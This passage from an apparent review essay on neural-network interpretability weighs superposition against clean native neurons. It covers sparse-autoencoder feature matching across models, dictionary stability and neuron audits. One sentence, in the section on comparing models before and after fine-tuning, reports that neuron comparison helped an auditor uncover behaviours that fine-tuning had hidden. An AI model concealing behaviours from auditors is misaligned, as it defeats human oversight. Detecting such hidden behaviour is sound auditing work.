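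The improvement might not come from undoing superposition. An autoencoder also applies a nonlinear function and gives the regression more predictors, and either change could help. Longon and colleagues used autoencoders with random weights to control for the extra predictors and the sparsity, but they acknowledge that a trained autoencoder might construct new representations instead of separating existing ones. There may be no gain for language. Zeng and Gallant (2025) found in *Disentangling Superpositions* that sparse features predicted fMRI responses to stories about as well as the usual dense ones, although the sparse features were easier to interpret.

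It is also uncertain whether brains use superposition at all. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) found directions in convolutional networks that were more meaningful to people than single units were. They found largely similar results in three sets of brain recordings. These results are consistent with superposition, but a simple rotation of the axes could also produce them.

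### Do the same features recur?

Matching features is useful only if different networks learn similar ones. Bangachev and colleagues found that sparse features from different models usually agree more than the dense responses they come from. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the vision models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's features predicted the other model's responses better than the first model's raw activity did. But they trained the autoencoders for each pair together, with an objective that favored features from one model that could reconstruct the other's responses. This training could make the features predict better even without superposition.

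In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature number was supposed to mean the same thing in all four. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate dictionaries. Of each model's 128 strongest features for the same piece of text, an average of 59 were common to all four. A typical feature's strength correlated at 0.79 between models, and the paper reports correlations 1.8 times as high as those from matching separately trained autoencoders.

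Training produced some of this agreement, because the models had to use the same features and reconstruct one another's responses. Ognev and colleagues therefore froze the dictionary and fitted new models to it. Each new model's features explained 97 to 101 per cent as much variance as the model's own dictionary did. This result shows that the frozen dictionary can describe models it was not built for, but it is weaker evidence that the new models would have produced the same features on their own, since their encoders learned to follow the existing ones.

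The shared features also had only partly similar roles. Scores for how each feature relates to the input correlated at 0.52 across models, and scores for how it affects the output correlated at 0.48. Two models may therefore detect the same thing but use it differently.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the responses of several language models into a common space and trains one autoencoder there. For the same text, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The overlap was just as high with a model left out of the autoencoder's training. The translation into a common space may account for part of the agreement.

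### How much comes from the autoencoder?

Learned features depend on choices unrelated to the network under study. Ognev and colleagues cite evidence that two autoencoders trained on the same network learn mostly different features if they start from different random weights. A poor match between two networks could therefore be due entirely to differences between the autoencoders.

The learned features also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary may have one feature for a broad category, while a larger one splits it into several narrower features. A small dictionary can also merge features that often occur together. For example, if trees always appear beside pavements, one feature for the combination saves space, but it doesn't work for a tree in a field.

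In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that features are more stable than this suggests. In their theory, a network has a fixed set of basic features, and larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested the theory on two models that turn a text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They counted two features as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

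| Comparison | Share of directions that matched |
|---|---|
| Dictionary of 4,096 features with every larger one | about 70% |
| Dictionaries trained on different texts | 26–59% |
| Principal components from different texts | at most 15% |

They also found that feature splitting can reverse. A feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier in the largest dictionaries. The dip disappeared when the smaller autoencoders could use as many features at once (k) as the largest ones. Some apparent instability may therefore come from setting k too low.

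These results make learned features more credible, but they also show how much a comparison could miss. If two autoencoders trained on different texts share only 40 per cent of their features for the same model, a 40 per cent match between two different models may be the highest the method can detect. Researchers could train at least two autoencoders on each network and use their agreement as a ceiling, much as they use agreement between people as a noise ceiling for brain data. They could also compare untrained networks to set a lower baseline, since two autoencoders might find similar features only because both networks received the same text.

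### The case for native neurons

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers abandoned individual neurons too soon. Cammarata helped find the circuit used to introduce the idea of superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into units for dogs so that later units could recover it. Cammarata now argues that no later unit recovers it, and that the researchers mistook ordinary generalisation for storage.

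Much of the new evidence comes from retraining Inception v1. Almost none of the units in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata judges 99 to 100 per cent of them easy to interpret in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller versions had more general units, such as one for all cars where a larger version had several for different kinds. If the networks relied on superposition, one would instead expect smaller versions to combine more unrelated things in the same unit.

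Cammarata reports a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. About 90 per cent of these responses had one main function, 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. Some apparent mixtures were connected by how they developed. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy".

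Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on how one treats weak responses and what counts as one job. That is a serious limitation, because almost any mixture could count as a single job if "related" is defined loosely enough. Tests that use a description to predict how a neuron will respond are more convincing.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on another Qwen model. A short description of a neuron was enough to tell passages that activated it from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely resembles what activates the neuron. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong responses with values simulated from its description, which undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage from silencing it. Silencing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert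 neurons' responses raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to seemingly unrelated texts about a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel. In both cases, it makes the word "John" more likely, as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. Because a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, a neuron used for two unrelated features should often add both, so the low rate is evidence against superposition among neurons.

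The reply *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token, or piece of text, to keep the increase in prediction error within the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models got larger, but the number rose from 14,000 to 286,000. The larger number makes large models harder to describe neuron by neuron, but it does not show that the neurons are polysemantic. The reply had not yet tested the 90 per cent figure.

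### Comparing two models

The two views may conflict less than they seem to, because much of their evidence comes from different parts of a network. The language-model evidence for native neurons concerns the hidden units of MLPs. Ognev and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, which has fewer units and must carry information from every layer. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but would cause too much interference in the MLPs. If so, researchers should match features in the residual stream and units in the MLPs.

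If superposition is widespread, a low unit-matching or RSA score is weak evidence about whether two models share features. To find out, researchers would have to extract features from both models with autoencoders, match them on new inputs, and report how much of each model's activity the features explain. Training the autoencoders separately would test whether the features agree without being trained to.

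If a model's native neurons are clean, researchers can skip the autoencoders. This is easiest when one model is a modified version of the other, because each neuron already has a known counterpart and no matching is necessary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a model before and after fine-tuning (extra training). The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden in the model.

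Independently trained models are harder to compare, because an easily interpreted neuron in one may have no counterpart in another. Suppose one model has a single unit for all cars, while a larger model has separate units for four kinds of car, each present in 1 per cent of images. Even if every unit detects its category perfectly, the general car unit has a correlation of only 0.49 with each specific unit. Regression can predict the general unit perfectly from the four specific ones, but the general unit explains only 24 per cent of the variance in each of them. Learned features have the same problem when one dictionary splits a category that another keeps whole.

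A direct test would match the MLP units of two independently trained language models, first as they are and then after separating them into features with autoencoders. If Cammarata is right and the models divide their concepts similarly, the autoencoders should improve the match only slightly. A large improvement would support superposition, unless autoencoders with random weights also produced one.
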